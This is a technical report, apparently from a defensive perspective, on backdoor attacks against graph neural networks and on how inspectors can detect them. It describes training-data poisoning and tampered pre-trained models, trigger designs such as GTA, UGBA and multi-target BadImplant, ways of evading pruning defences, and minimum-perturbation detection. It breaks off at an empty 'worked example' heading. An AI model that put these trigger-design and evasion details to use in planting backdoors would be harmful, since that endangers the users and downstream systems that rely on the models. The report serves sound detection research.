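# Detecting backdoored graph neural networks, and the limits of measuring trigger size

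## What a backdoored graph neural network is and what an inspector must decide

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. Engineers use GNNs to analyse malware, flag fraudulent payments and screen chemical compounds. A backdoored GNN is one that an attacker has trained or altered to work normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it outputs a class the attacker chose in advance. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, worked at about the same time, and each group claimed the first such attack.

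An inspector must decide whether such a model is safe to deploy. The inspector learns little from ordinary testing, because a good backdoor barely changes the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

### How a GNN classifies a graph

Molecules are an easy example because chemists already draw them as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The textbook chapter *Graph Neural Networks* uses methanol, which has six atoms. The carbon bonds to three hydrogens and the oxygen, which bonds to the fourth hydrogen. Each atom is described by a short list of numbers called a feature vector. With one slot each for carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, the carbon is (1, 0, 0), every hydrogen is (0, 1, 0) and the oxygen is (0, 0, 1). A table called the adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever two atoms share a bond and a 0 everywhere else. The network receives only the feature vectors and the adjacency matrix.

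It then computes a new vector for every atom by combining the atom's own vector with those of its neighbours. This is neighbourhood aggregation, and the network repeats it several times. Xi and colleagues write round $k$ as

$$Z^{(k)} = \text{Aggregate}\left(A, Z^{(k-1)}; \theta^{(k)}\right),$$

where $Z^{(k)}$ holds all the node vectors after that round, $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $\theta^{(k)}$ stands for the weights that training adjusts.

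Suppose the combining is plain averaging, without the weights. A hydrogen attached to the carbon starts at (0, 1, 0). After one round its vector is the average of its own and the carbon's, (0.5, 0.5, 0), which includes nothing from the oxygen. The carbon's vector has meanwhile become (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). In the second round, averaging the hydrogen's vector with the carbon's new one gives (0.35, 0.55, 0.10), where the 0.10 comes from the oxygen two bonds away. Each additional round, or layer, extends the reach by one bond.

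To label the whole molecule, the readout combines the six atoms' vectors into one. Here it averages them, which gives roughly (0.30, 0.51, 0.19) after two rounds. A classifier then turns that vector into a class such as "toxic".

That is graph classification, in which the network gives a whole graph one label. In node classification, the network skips the readout and labels each node from its own vector. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a karate club that splits in two, where the task is to predict which side each member joins. The same sort of data can often be used for either task. Xi and colleagues treat Bitcoin transactions as a single graph of 5,664 nodes and classify each node as legitimate or illicit. Zhang and colleagues turn 658 labelled transactions into 658 small graphs, each made of one transaction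 and those it exchanged money with, and classify the graphs.

In graph classification, the readout pools every node, so a trigger anywhere in the graph can affect the graph's single label. In node classification, a trigger can affect only nodes within $K$ steps of it, where $K$ is the number of layers.

### The two conditions of a backdoor

Write $f$ for the part of the model that turns a graph into a vector and $h$ for the classifier that follows. Let $f_{\theta_0}$ be the original network and $f_\theta$ the backdoored one, and let $m(G; g_t)$ be the graph $G$ with the trigger $g_t$ put into it. The attacker's target class is $y_t$. Xi and colleagues define the attacker's aim by two equations, meant to hold for any graph in the task:

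$$h(f_\theta(m(G; g_t))) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(f_\theta(G)) = h(f_{\theta_0}(G)).$$

Under the first, the backdoored model assigns every graph with the trigger to the target class. Under the second, it agrees with the original model on every graph without the trigger, including those the original misclassifies.

Real attacks satisfy both only approximately, so researchers measure how close they come. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model assigns to the target class. The clean accuracy drop (CAD) is how much less accurate the backdoored model is than an untampered one on ordinary inputs. Researchers also use CAD for the accuracy lost when a defence is applied.

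A raw ASR can overstate the effect of an attack. Zhang and colleagues count only test graphs whose true class differs from the target, so correct answers don't count as successes. Even so, on their Bitcoin graphs a clean GNN mistakenly put 40% of these graphs into the target class without any trigger. The backdoored GNN reached 78% with the trigger present, so about half of that figure is ordinary error. On their Twitter graphs, where the task is to spot fake accounts, the rate rose from 19% to 82%, a much clearer effect. Accuracy on clean graphs fell by only two or three percentage points on all three of their datasets, and an inspector without the original model for comparison would have no reason to find that odd.

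Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both use altered inputs to get wrong answers. A backdoor attacker also tampers with the model, directly or through its training data. The maker of an adversarial example leaves the model alone and changes the input slightly to exploit weaknesses left by honest training. Zhang and colleagues add that adversarial examples need a newly optimised change for every graph, whereas their backdoor reuses one trigger. This second contrast does not hold for all backdoors, because the attack by Xi and colleagues computes a separate trigger for each graph.

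Even a clean model can be pushed into predicting the wrong class, sometimes without much skill. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a random subgraph into graphs from COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, the share of a clean GNN's predictions that fell in the target class rose from 25% to 52%. They attribute this to the target class having the most training graphs, which biases the network's mistakes towards it. Finding a change that flips predictions therefore proves little by itself, and the inspector must also show that the predictions flip more easily than they would in a clean model.

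### How a backdoor gets in

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker picks a fraction of the training graphs (5% by default in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues), inserts the trigger into each and changes its label to the target class. When the victim trains a network on this data in the usual way, the network learns to associate the trigger with the target class. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of its architecture, only a way to contribute data, for instance when a company crowdsources graphs from its users. *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible attack on traffic control. The attacker would add regular pulses of fictitious vehicles to rush-hour training data and relabel the congested road as free-flowing. Later, the attacker would replay the pulses through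 spoofed roadside messages to cut the green light short.

In the other route, the attacker supplies a pre-trained model. Many users download a GNN that someone else trained on a large dataset, attach a small classifier of their own, and fine-tune the combination by training it a little further on their own task. In the threat model of Xi and colleagues, the supplier alters the network's weights but not its architecture, since a user could catch a changed architecture by checking the specification. The attacker has a small sample of the data from the user's task, often about 1%, but doesn't know the classifier or the fine-tuning method.

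A backdoor planted under those conditions can still work because the attacker targets the vectors that $f$ outputs rather than the final labels. The attacker adjusts the weights until graphs with the trigger produce vectors close to those of genuine target-class graphs, and most simple classifiers will then give both the same label. Xi and colleagues tested this on a network pre-trained on 456,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database and then fine-tuned to recognise toxic compounds. Their attack, the Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA), reached an ASR of 96.4% with a CAD of 0.1 percentage points, against a clean accuracy of 94.1%. When they replaced the final classifier with naive Bayes, a random forest or gradient boosting, the ASR stayed between 90.1% and 99.5%. The supplier can also refit the classifier that ships with the model so that the model achieves its advertised accuracy when tested.

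The evidence available to an inspector depends on how the backdoor was introduced. A company that trained on poisoned graphs still has those graphs and can search them. Someone who downloaded a tampered network has only the weights and whatever clean data they can gather.

### Three jobs that all go by the name of detection

Researchers use "detection" for three different jobs, and a good result on one of them says very little about the others.

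| Job | Question | What the inspector must have | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inspection | Is this finished model backdoored? | The weights, and usually some clean graphs from each class | A benign model for the same task, as a reference |
| Training-data cleansing | Which training graphs or nodes did someone poison? | The training data with its labels | A model trained on that data, to probe how each node affects predictions |
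| Input screening | Does this incoming graph carry a trigger? | The incoming graph and a model to run it through | Trusted clean graphs, to set the alarm threshold |

Inspection methods differ considerably in what they require. Xi and colleagues used 100 graphs from each of two classes in their inspection experiment, and they ran the same search on a benign GNN for comparison. Requirements also vary among methods for other kinds of neural network. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest whose entrants had only the model's parameters and clean samples equal to 1% of the training set; the existing method that the winning team started from was correct about 60% of the time. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a method that needs no clean data and feeds random noise into the model's final layers to see whether one class responds abnormally.

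*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) instead trains a detector on a collection of clean and backdoored image classifiers. The best version separates the two almost perfectly, but every model in the collection has the same architecture, and the test uses only the three attacks used in training. An inspector with one unfamiliar GNN has no such collection. Even a single benign reference model can be hard to get, since a user who already had a trustworthy model for the task would often have no reason to download another.

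Training-data cleansing is for a defender who has the poisoned training graph. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume this defender does not know the target class, the trigger nodes or the victim nodes they attach to. Their method hides one node's features at a time and measures how far the predictions for its neighbours move. It also measures how well a second network can reconstruct the hidden features from the surroundings, because trigger nodes tend to be unusually predictable from one another. Across their tests, it found 94.57% of the victim nodes, and 98.52% of the nodes it flagged as victims were victims. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) makes the same assumptions and looks for nodes whose features fit badly with their neighbourhood. Both methods then train a new, cleaner model, so they help whoever owns the data but not a buyer who has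 only the weights.

Input screening happens after deployment. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) reviews one method in which the defender scores incoming graphs with an explainability tool (software that estimates which parts of a graph drove a prediction), sets a threshold from trusted clean graphs, and removes any graph that scores above it. The survey finds that defences for GNNs mostly filter or detect samples in this way, which leaves comparatively little work on model inspection.

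The three verdicts can also differ. A model may train on poisoned graphs without learning the backdoor, and a trigger may have no particular effect on a clean model. Finding that a model is backdoored does not identify the poisoned graphs, or even the trigger unless the method recovers it. Anyone about to deploy a finished GNN faces the task of model inspection, so this report focuses on it from here on. The other two tasks matter mainly as sources of further evidence for it.

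### Three quantities that all go by the name of trigger size

Trigger size most often means the number of nodes in the trigger. Xi and colleagues use three nodes by default for graph classification and six for node classification. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang and colleagues also use three by default, but they attach extra nodes to a victim, whereas Xi and colleagues replace existing nodes in the graph. Triggers with the same number of nodes can therefore change a graph by different amounts.

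Size can also mean the trigger's share of the graph. Three nodes are half of a methanol molecule, about 16% of an average molecule in the toxicity dataset that Xi and colleagues use (18.67 nodes), and about 0.5% of an average graph in their Windows malware dataset (606 nodes). Zhang and colleagues fix the share, so the count varies by dataset. Their default is 20% of the average number of nodes, rounded up, which gives 3 nodes for Bitcoin, 13 for Twitter and 15 for COLLAB.

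The last meaning of trigger size is how much an attacker has to change a given graph to insert the trigger. Zhang and colleagues rewire existing nodes, so a natural measure is the number of edges added or removed, which is at most $t(t-1)/2$ for a trigger of $t$ nodes. Their 20% default therefore allows up to 3 changed edges on Bitcoin, 78 on Twitter and 105 on COLLAB. Xi and colleagues also count changes to node features and add up the absolute differences, which gives the L1 distance. On methanol, turning one hydrogen into an oxygen changes one entry of its feature vector from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, for a distance of 2 before any bonds change. Doing that to three hydrogens brings the total to 6. If the three atoms and their bonds already match the trigger, the distance is zero.

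The central inspection test in Xi and colleagues' work measures how much a trigger must change a graph. An attacker can reduce that change while keeping the trigger's node count the same, by choosing a trigger that resembles what each graph already contains.

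## The triggers an inspection must be able to find

To measure a trigger, an inspector must first search for it, and a search can find only the kinds of trigger it covers. A search that tries one pattern on every graph may miss a backdoor whose pattern changes from graph to graph, and a search that edits only node features may miss a trigger made of edges. Published attacks differ on both points, as well as in how much they alter the graph and how many classes they target.

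### A random subgraph shared by every graph

Zhang and colleagues rewire randomly chosen nodes into a fixed pattern of edges. Their only node feature is degree, the number of edges a node has, so rewiring also changes the features.

Three numbers describe the attack: the number of nodes in the trigger, its density, and the share of training graphs that carry it. The density of a trigger with $t$ nodes and $e$ edges is

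$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)},$$

the fraction of node pairs that an edge connects. At a density of 1 every pair is connected, which makes the trigger a complete subgraph. Zhang and colleagues avoid complete subgraphs because a defender could simply search for them. Their default trigger instead connects each pair with probability 0.8.

That is still much denser than the surrounding graphs, which have average densities of 0.34 on Bitcoin, 0.52 on Twitter and 0.51 on COLLAB. These densities give a rough estimate of how many edges the trigger changes. A pair of nodes changes if it is connected in the trigger but was not in the original graph, or the reverse. On Twitter the chance of this is 0.8 × 0.477 + 0.2 × 0.523, or about 0.49, so a 13-node trigger changes around 38 of its 78 pairs. The same calculation gives about 2 of 3 pairs on Bitcoin and 52 of 105 on COLLAB. The typical change is therefore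 well below the maximum for that number of nodes.

The success rate rises with the trigger's node count, its density and the share of poisoned graphs. With a 19-node trigger, 30% of the size of the average Twitter graph, the backdoored model assigned 90% of the non-target test graphs to the target class, and its accuracy on clean graphs was only 0.03 lower. The choice of GNN architecture made little difference, with success rates between 81% and 84% for the three tested at the default settings on Twitter.

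The trigger also has to stand out from what the graphs already contain. Zhang and colleagues tried two other random generators, whose patterns look more like pieces of real networks, and both gave lower success rates. In another experiment, they deleted random edges from the Twitter graphs and used a trigger with a density of 0.3. The attack tended to be less effective on denser graphs, with an extra dip where their density matched the trigger's. This helps the inspector a little, because an attacker who relies on a shared pattern of edges has a reason to make it unusual.

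Unusual patterns can still be hard to spot. Zhang and colleagues ran a dense-subgraph detector on graphs that carried the trigger and gave it the trigger's exact size. The detector found the trigger in 13% of the Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the COLLAB graphs. When they deleted the edges of whatever subgraph it picked out, accuracy on clean graphs fell to between 53% and 59%, and the attack still succeeded at least 71% of the time.

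When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger pattern for every graph, keeping the size and density the same, the attack's success rate on Twitter fell only from 82% to 81%. They suspect that the patterns were similar enough for the network to treat them alike. An inspector trying to recover the trigger from a finished model could therefore find a pattern the attacker never used and still be right that the model has a backdoor.

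The trigger's success on Twitter also depended on its position. It worked 82% of the time on randomly chosen nodes, 68% on the nodes with the most edges, 55% on those with the fewest, and 28% on a tightly connected group. Position hardly mattered on COLLAB. A search that tries only one position per graph could therefore test the right pattern and measure very little effect.

### From a shared trigger to a fitted one

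Xi and colleagues compare three designs that give the attacker progressively more freedom: two simpler ones, BL-I and BL-II, and their own attack, GTA.

BL-I's trigger is a complete subgraph whose nodes all have the same feature vector, which the attacker optimises. At the default size of three nodes, the subgraph is a triangle. Triangles are rare in molecules, where most rings have five or six atoms. The molecules in the toxicity dataset average 18.67 atoms and 19.20 bonds, which allows only one or two rings per molecule on average.

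BL-II also optimises which of the trigger's nodes to connect, and each node has its own features, but it still uses the same trigger on every graph. GTA uses a small neural network to tailor the trigger to each graph. The network takes in the part of the graph that the trigger will replace, along with its surroundings, and produces the trigger's edges and features.

The attack also looks for the place where the trigger needs the fewest edge changes. In methanol, a triangle could go on a hydrogen, the carbon and the oxygen. Two of the three bonds already exist, so the only structural change is one new bond.

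The table gives the success rates on the toxicity task for the network pre-trained on ChEMBL when the attacker has different amounts of task data.

| Share of the task's data | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 78.0% | 78.8% | 92.5% |
| 1% | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 99.2% |

When the attacker has 1% of the data, optimising the shared trigger's edges and separate features adds 2.5 percentage points, and fitting the trigger to each graph adds another 10.4. With 5% of the data, fitting adds only about five points. Ordinary error can explain little of these figures, because the clean model is 94.1% accurate and the target class makes up 13% of the dataset. Without a trigger, the model could therefore put at most about 7% of the other graphs into the target class.

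The three designs also change the structure of the graph by different amounts. Algebraic connectivity, which is low when a graph is easy to split in two, changes by 8.1% on average under BL-I, 1.7% under BL-II and 1.1% under GTA. Most of the reduction comes from replacing the complete subgraph, which BL-II does with a trigger that all graphs share. GTA fits the trigger to each graph, which reduces the change only slightly more.

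This suggests that much of GTA's advantage at this size comes from the features. Three nodes can form only four shapes, with zero, one, two or three edges between them, so the attack has little room to tailor the structure. In their graph-classification experiments, Xi and colleagues let the attack change every feature of the trigger nodes. Searching only over edges would probably be less useful to an inspector than searching over features.

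When Xi and colleagues increased the trigger size from two to six nodes, the success rates rose steadily for all three designs, though less for GTA than for BL-I and BL-II. Larger triggers also reduced accuracy on clean graphs, but always by less than 3.6 percentage points. An attacker with a shared trigger therefore has a reason to enlarge it, while one using GTA can keep the trigger small.

In node classification, success first rose and then fell slightly as Xi and colleagues increased the trigger size from 3 to 15 nodes. The trigger in this task has to change the labels of all the unlabelled nodes within reach, and a larger trigger reaches more of them. At the default size of six nodes, GTA succeeded on 89.7% of the affected nodes in the Bitcoin graph and 69.1% in a graph of Facebook pages, compared with 52.1% and 42.6% for BL-I.

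A trigger's strength also depends on how many node features the attacker may change. Raising this limit from 1% to 50% of each trigger node's features increased GTA's success on Bitcoin by 15%. Adding nodes to the trigger could weaken the attack when the limit was 1%, but strengthened it when the limit was 50%. An inspector can therefore infer little about a trigger's strength from its node count alone.

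### Triggers made only of edges

In many applications the attacker cannot change the graph freely, because the graph describes something that has to keep working. Xi and colleagues study this with Android apps. They represent each app as a call graph, where nodes are pieces of code and edges are calls between them. The dataset has 211 apps, about half of them malicious, and their graphs average 5,736 nodes and 25,235 edges.

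In the edges-only version, a node's features identify the programming interface it uses. The attacker cannot change these features or remove existing calls, and can add only calls that do nothing. Under these rules, GTA reached a success rate of 94.3%, compared with 97.2% when it could rewire the graph without regard to the app. Clean accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points.

Xi and colleagues installed the altered apps, confirmed that they still worked, and checked that the added calls were still present after the apps were converted back into graphs. The comparison rests on few apps, because only half of the dataset was available for the final task, so three percentage points correspond to about three apps at most. Still, the attack worked under a constraint that rules out all deletions and feature changes. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who decompiled the app might find the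 useless calls and remove them.

An inspector of a malware detector should apply the same rules to the search. Without them, the search may return a small change that no working app could contain, such as deleting the calls that make the malware malicious. That would reveal a weakness in the model, but nobody could use it as a trigger.

Molecules raise a similar problem, because an altered molecular graph may not correspond to a real compound. Xi and colleagues point out that this is very hard to check, and the toxicity experiments do not address it. In the methanol example, the triangle leaves a hydrogen with two bonds, so a chemist would reject the drawing at once. The 96.4% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who can submit an altered graph file. Someone who had to supply an actual substance would have far fewer triggers to choose from.

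### Triggers made only of features

The opposite approach keeps every edge and changes the node features. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example by Xu and colleagues for node classification. That attack uses an explainability tool to find the features that matter most for a node's label, then modifies them to form the trigger. The pattern is the same for every target node.

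Dong and colleagues' attack, ABARC, adapts its changes to each input. For graph classification, it changes the features of randomly chosen nodes, and the number of nodes depends on the size of the graph. Neither a search over edges nor a comparison of the graph's structure before and after these changes would find anything.

Neighbourhood aggregation and the readout dilute an attacker's changes to node features. Dong and colleagues conclude that an attacker who does not alter the edges can make a large change to a few nodes or a smaller change to many.

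Ignoring aggregation, suppose the readout averages the features of methanol's six atoms. Increasing one feature by 6 on a single atom raises that feature's average by 1, and so does increasing it by 1 on all six atoms. The L1 distance is 6 in both cases, but the second trigger is six times the size of the first by node count.

Large feature changes can also reveal an attack. A real atom in the methanol example has a single 1 in its feature vector, so an atom with the features (0.4, 0.9, 0.2) is clearly artificial. Dong and colleagues criticise GTA for putting no realistic limits on the features it produces. Their attack keeps each value within the normal range for that feature and preserves the feature's type, so a yes-or-no feature stays yes or no. It also limits how far the altered graph may differ from the original.

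These limits make the altered inputs harder to screen, but an inspector can use them too. A search that allows only legal feature values has fewer candidates to try, and any trigger it finds is more likely to be one an attacker could have used. ABARC leaves the edges unchanged in graph classification, but in node classification it also removes some edges around the target node to keep the neighbours from weakening the trigger's effect.

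### Triggers attached to a single node

In a social network, an attacker usually cannot control other people's accounts but can create new ones and connect them to a target. Several attacks on node classification work this way, adding a small group of new nodes and linking it to the node whose label the attacker wants to change.

*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) first shows that earlier triggers of this kind are easy to remove. Connected nodes in real networks tend to resemble each other, but trigger nodes often look nothing like the nodes they attach to. Dai and colleagues adapted GTA to poison a citation graph of 169,343 papers, and the attack had a success rate of 94.8%. Deleting the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes cut the success rate to 1.4% and lowered accuracy on clean nodes by only about one percentage point.

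Their own attack, UGBA, avoids this by making the trigger nodes resemble both the target node and each other. It also chooses which training nodes to poison, favouring ones typical of their surroundings, so it needs fewer of them. On the same citation graph it poisoned 160 nodes, fewer than one in a thousand. Averaged over three GNN architectures, it succeeded 96.6% of the time, and 93.1% after the same kind of pruning. With the same 160 nodes, GTA's success rate fell from 75.0% to practically zero after pruning.

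UGBA uses three new nodes by default, but it can succeed with fewer. In a separate test on the citation graph, the attack succeeded 83.0% of the time with one node and 98.9% with two, and using up to five brought no further gain. Against a stronger defence, which also discarded the labels of nodes on the deleted edges, it succeeded 65.2% of the time with one node and 94.0% with two.

The L1 distance does not apply directly to these triggers, because Xi and colleagues compare each trigger node with the node it replaces, and an attached trigger doesn't replace any nodes. An inspector has to decide how much a new node adds to the distance. If all its features and edges count, even a very ordinary-looking node adds a lot, but if only its difference from the target node counts, it could add almost nothing.

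UGBA uses yet another measure to enforce similarity, cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (10, 10, 0) have the highest possible cosine similarity, yet the L1 distance between them is 18. A trigger node can therefore pass UGBA's similarity test and still have features unlike those of any real node.

A 2024 attack called DPGBA tries to make triggers look ordinary in a broader sense, by keeping them within the normal range of the data. To do this, it trains the trigger generator with an adversarial network, according to Liu and Li's *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025). On Pubmed, a citation graph of medical papers, they measured success rates of 92.6% for DPGBA and 92.5% for UGBA against a conventionally trained GNN.

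Both attacks became much weaker when Liu and Li used the same kinds of trigger against a model built with graph prompt learning, which adapts a pre-trained network by learning small additions to its input. DPGBA's success rate fell to 19.6% and UGBA's to 38.2%. The model was only 43.3% accurate without any attack, so the result may not hold for better models.

Liu and Li propose a design partway between shared and adaptive triggers, in which the attacker keeps a small pool of triggers and gives each target node the one that resembles it most. The pool starts from real subgraphs around nodes of the target class, which the attack then optimises. An inspector who recovers one of these may mistake it for a normal reason for assigning the class. A search for a single trigger that works on every node could also fail, even though a handful would be enough.

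### Poisoned training data with correct labels

The poisoning attacks described so far leave wrong labels in the training data, and the data's owner can look for them. A clean-label attack avoids this check by leaving the labels unchanged. The attacker adds the trigger to examples that already belong to the target class, and the network learns to treat the trigger as another sign of that class.

Dai and colleagues credit Xu and Picek with a 2022 attack on GNNs that leaves the labels unchanged. In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) mention another, for graph classification, that selects training examples that are hard to classify. This makes sense because a network that can already classify a graph easily is unlikely to learn much from the trigger.

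Clean-label poisoning plants a backdoor using correctly labeled training examples, and the trigger can be any of the kinds above. The correct labels make the backdoor harder to detect by checking the training data. They make less difference to someone who inspects the finished model, because the trigger still has to push inputs from other classes into the target class.

### Several triggers in one model

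Most graph backdoors have one target class. The attack by Khan and colleagues puts several triggers into the same model, each with its own target class. An attacker could then choose which wrong answer the model gives at the time of use.

Each trigger is a random subgraph, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack, but Khan and colleagues add it to the graph instead of rewiring existing nodes. By default, a single edge joins it to a randomly chosen node. The trigger has 20% as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset, or 10% for datasets with large graphs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that they turn into graphs of image patches, this is about 24 new nodes added to a graph of 118.

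Adding the triggers works far better than replacing parts of the graph. With three triggers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, replacement gave success rates of 2.5%, 21.9% and 78.1%, and cut the model's accuracy on clean graphs from 90.6% to 18.1%. When Khan and colleagues added the triggers instead, all three succeeded more than 99.8% of the time and accuracy stayed at 90.5%. They attribute the failure of replacement to interference between the triggers and damage to the original graphs. On CIFAR-10, however, replacement gave success rates of 99% or above for all three triggers.

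Khan and colleagues then gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own trigger. The average success rate was 99.87%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.13 percentage points from a modest 52.56%. The success rate counts every test graph, including those already in the target class, but including them makes a negligible difference at rates this high.

This takes a lot of poisoned data. Each trigger goes into 5% of the training graphs from every class except its target. With ten triggers, the number of poisoned graphs is about 45% of the original training set, so anyone with access to the data would have many of them to find.

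The triggers can be much smaller than the default. On CIFAR-10, all three triggers still had success rates of at least 99% at a size of 2%, or two to three nodes, and edge density made almost no difference. These graphs have node features, and Khan and colleagues give the trigger nodes random ones, which may be enough for the network to recognise them.

The choice of trigger matters more when graphs have no features of their own. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, larger triggers needed to be sparser. Triggers 20% the size of the average graph worked best with 2% to 10% of their node pairs connected, while triggers 5% the size worked best with 10% to 20% connected. Zhang and colleagues' finding that denser triggers work better does not hold here.

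An inspector should therefore search for a trigger into every class and be ready to find more than one. A test that looks for a single class that is unusually easy to reach could have trouble, because if all ten classes have a trigger, none of them will necessarily stand out. Khan and colleagues tested their attack against two defences, randomised smoothing and fine-pruning, neither of which searches a finished model for its triggers.

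### The main designs side by side

Sizes are the defaults in each attack's own experiments.

| Design | Shared or adaptive | What it changes | Target classes | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random subgraph | Shared | Edges, plus any features that depend on them | One | 20% of the average graph (3 to 15 nodes) |
| BL-I | Shared | Edges and features; complete subgraph with one feature vector | One | 3 nodes for graph classification, 6 for node classification |
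| BL-II | Shared | Edges and features | One | Same as BL-I |
| GTA | Adaptive | Edges and features; added edges only in one Android test | One | Same as BL-I |
| ABARC, graph classification | Adaptive | Features only | One | Depends on the size of the graph |
| UGBA | Adaptive | Adds new nodes with their own edges and features | One | 3 nodes |
| BadImplant | Shared, with one trigger per target | Adds new nodes with their own edges and features | Three by default, up to ten | 10% or 20% of the average graph |

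## Measuring the smallest change that flips a model's predictions

The test that Xi and colleagues ran on graphs began as a test for image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed searching for the smallest patch that makes a trained model assign every image to a chosen class. The inspector repeats the search for each class, and a class that needs a much smaller patch than the others is a likely backdoor target.

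### The search for images

A patch in Neural Cleanse consists of a pattern and a mask. The pattern $p$ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pattern covers the original. A pixel with colour $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p.$$

A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel completely, and 0 leaves it unchanged. Real triggers mostly use 0 or 1, but the search allows values in between so it can adjust the patch gradually. Every image gets the same mask and pattern.

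For a candidate class $y$ and a classifier $F$, the search minimises

$$\ell\big(y, F(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the classifier puts the patched images into class $y$. The second adds up the mask values, so it penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets how much size matters. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images while it shrinks. Only the mask counts towards the size. A 4-by-4 white square has size 16 whatever colours it covers.

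The method depends on an assumption about how backdoors work. Suppose an attacker has planted a trigger of size $|T_t|$ that sends any image to class $t$. The smallest change that does this can't be larger than $|T_t|$, because the trigger itself is one such change. Wang and colleagues also assume that the other classes are much harder to reach. With $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ for the smallest change that sends every image to class $i$, they write

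$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}.$$

The first inequality holds because the trigger works. The second assumes that attackers keep their triggers small and that ordinary training doesn't let an equally small change move inputs into another class. Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a shortcut because the same small change moves an image from any class into the target class.

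They tested the search on six backdoored models. Four learned their backdoors from poisoned training images. For the other two, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons.

| Task | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171.11 |
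| Faces of 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.24 |

All the recovered triggers succeeded more than 97.5% of the time. In the first four models they appeared in the same place as the originals, but in the last two they appeared elsewhere and looked different, because the search had found other, much smaller patches that set off the same backdoor. The result therefore measures how small a change is enough to reach the target class, and that change may be far smaller than the attacker's trigger.

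### From images to graphs

The same mask can be applied to every image because pixels correspond by position, so the top-left pixel of one photograph matches the top-left pixel of the next. Nodes in different graphs don't correspond this way. They are listed in an arbitrary order, so the third atom in one molecule's file has no particular relation to the third atom in another's. A search on graphs therefore has to choose the nodes to change in each graph separately.

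Xi and colleagues handle this by replacing a small subgraph of each graph with a candidate trigger. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample clean graphs from every class.
2. Choose a candidate class $y$ and set aside the graphs that already belong to it.
3. Search for a trigger that makes the model output $y$ when it replaces a subgraph in each of the remaining graphs.
4. Record the cost of the replacement in each graph.
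5. Repeat the search for every other class.

In the toxicity experiment, the attacker's target was class 1, so the search for the smallest change that flips predictions to class 1 used the 100 molecules sampled from class 0. The search in the other direction used the 100 sampled from class 1.

To define the cost, let the trigger $g_t$ have nodes $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, and let the subgraph $g$ that it replaces have nodes $u_1, \ldots, u_n$. Each node has a vector $X$. The cost is the L1 distance between the two lists of vectors joined end to end:

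$$\Delta(g_t, g) = \big\lVert [X_{v_1}, \ldots, X_{v_n}] - [X_{u_1}, \ldots, X_{u_n}] \big\rVert_1.$$

Xi and colleagues intend this to cover changes to both features and connections, which requires a node's vector to describe its connections as well as its own attributes. The formula doesn't specify the encoding, and the choice of encoding affects the result.

The minimum perturbation cost (MPC) of class $y$ is then

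$$\text{MPC}(y) = \min_{g_t} \sum_{G \in D_{\setminus y}} \ \min_{g \subset G} \Delta(g_t, g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(f_\theta(G \ominus g \oplus g_t)\big) = y.$$

Here $D_{\setminus y}$ is the set of sampled graphs from all classes except $y$, and $G \ominus g \oplus g_t$ is the graph $G$ after the trigger has replaced $g$. The inner minimum picks the place in each graph where inserting the trigger changes the graph least. The constraint allows only places where the replacement makes the model predict class $y$. The sum adds the sizes of these changes over all the graphs, and the outer minimum picks the trigger with the smallest total.

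The total change needed to flip a model's predictions grows with the number of graphs. If an inspector has 100 graphs from one class and 50 from the other, the two totals are not comparable, so the average change per graph is a better measure. The size of the change for each graph is also worth keeping, because a statistical test can compare the distributions for the two classes.

The formula can also give a change of zero for graphs that the model already misclassifies. Suppose the model puts a class-0 molecule into class 1 before anything is changed. If the search may choose a different trigger for each graph, it can replace three atoms with exact copies of themselves, so the measured change is zero. Leaving such graphs in the sample mixes the model's ordinary errors into the measurement.

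### A worked example

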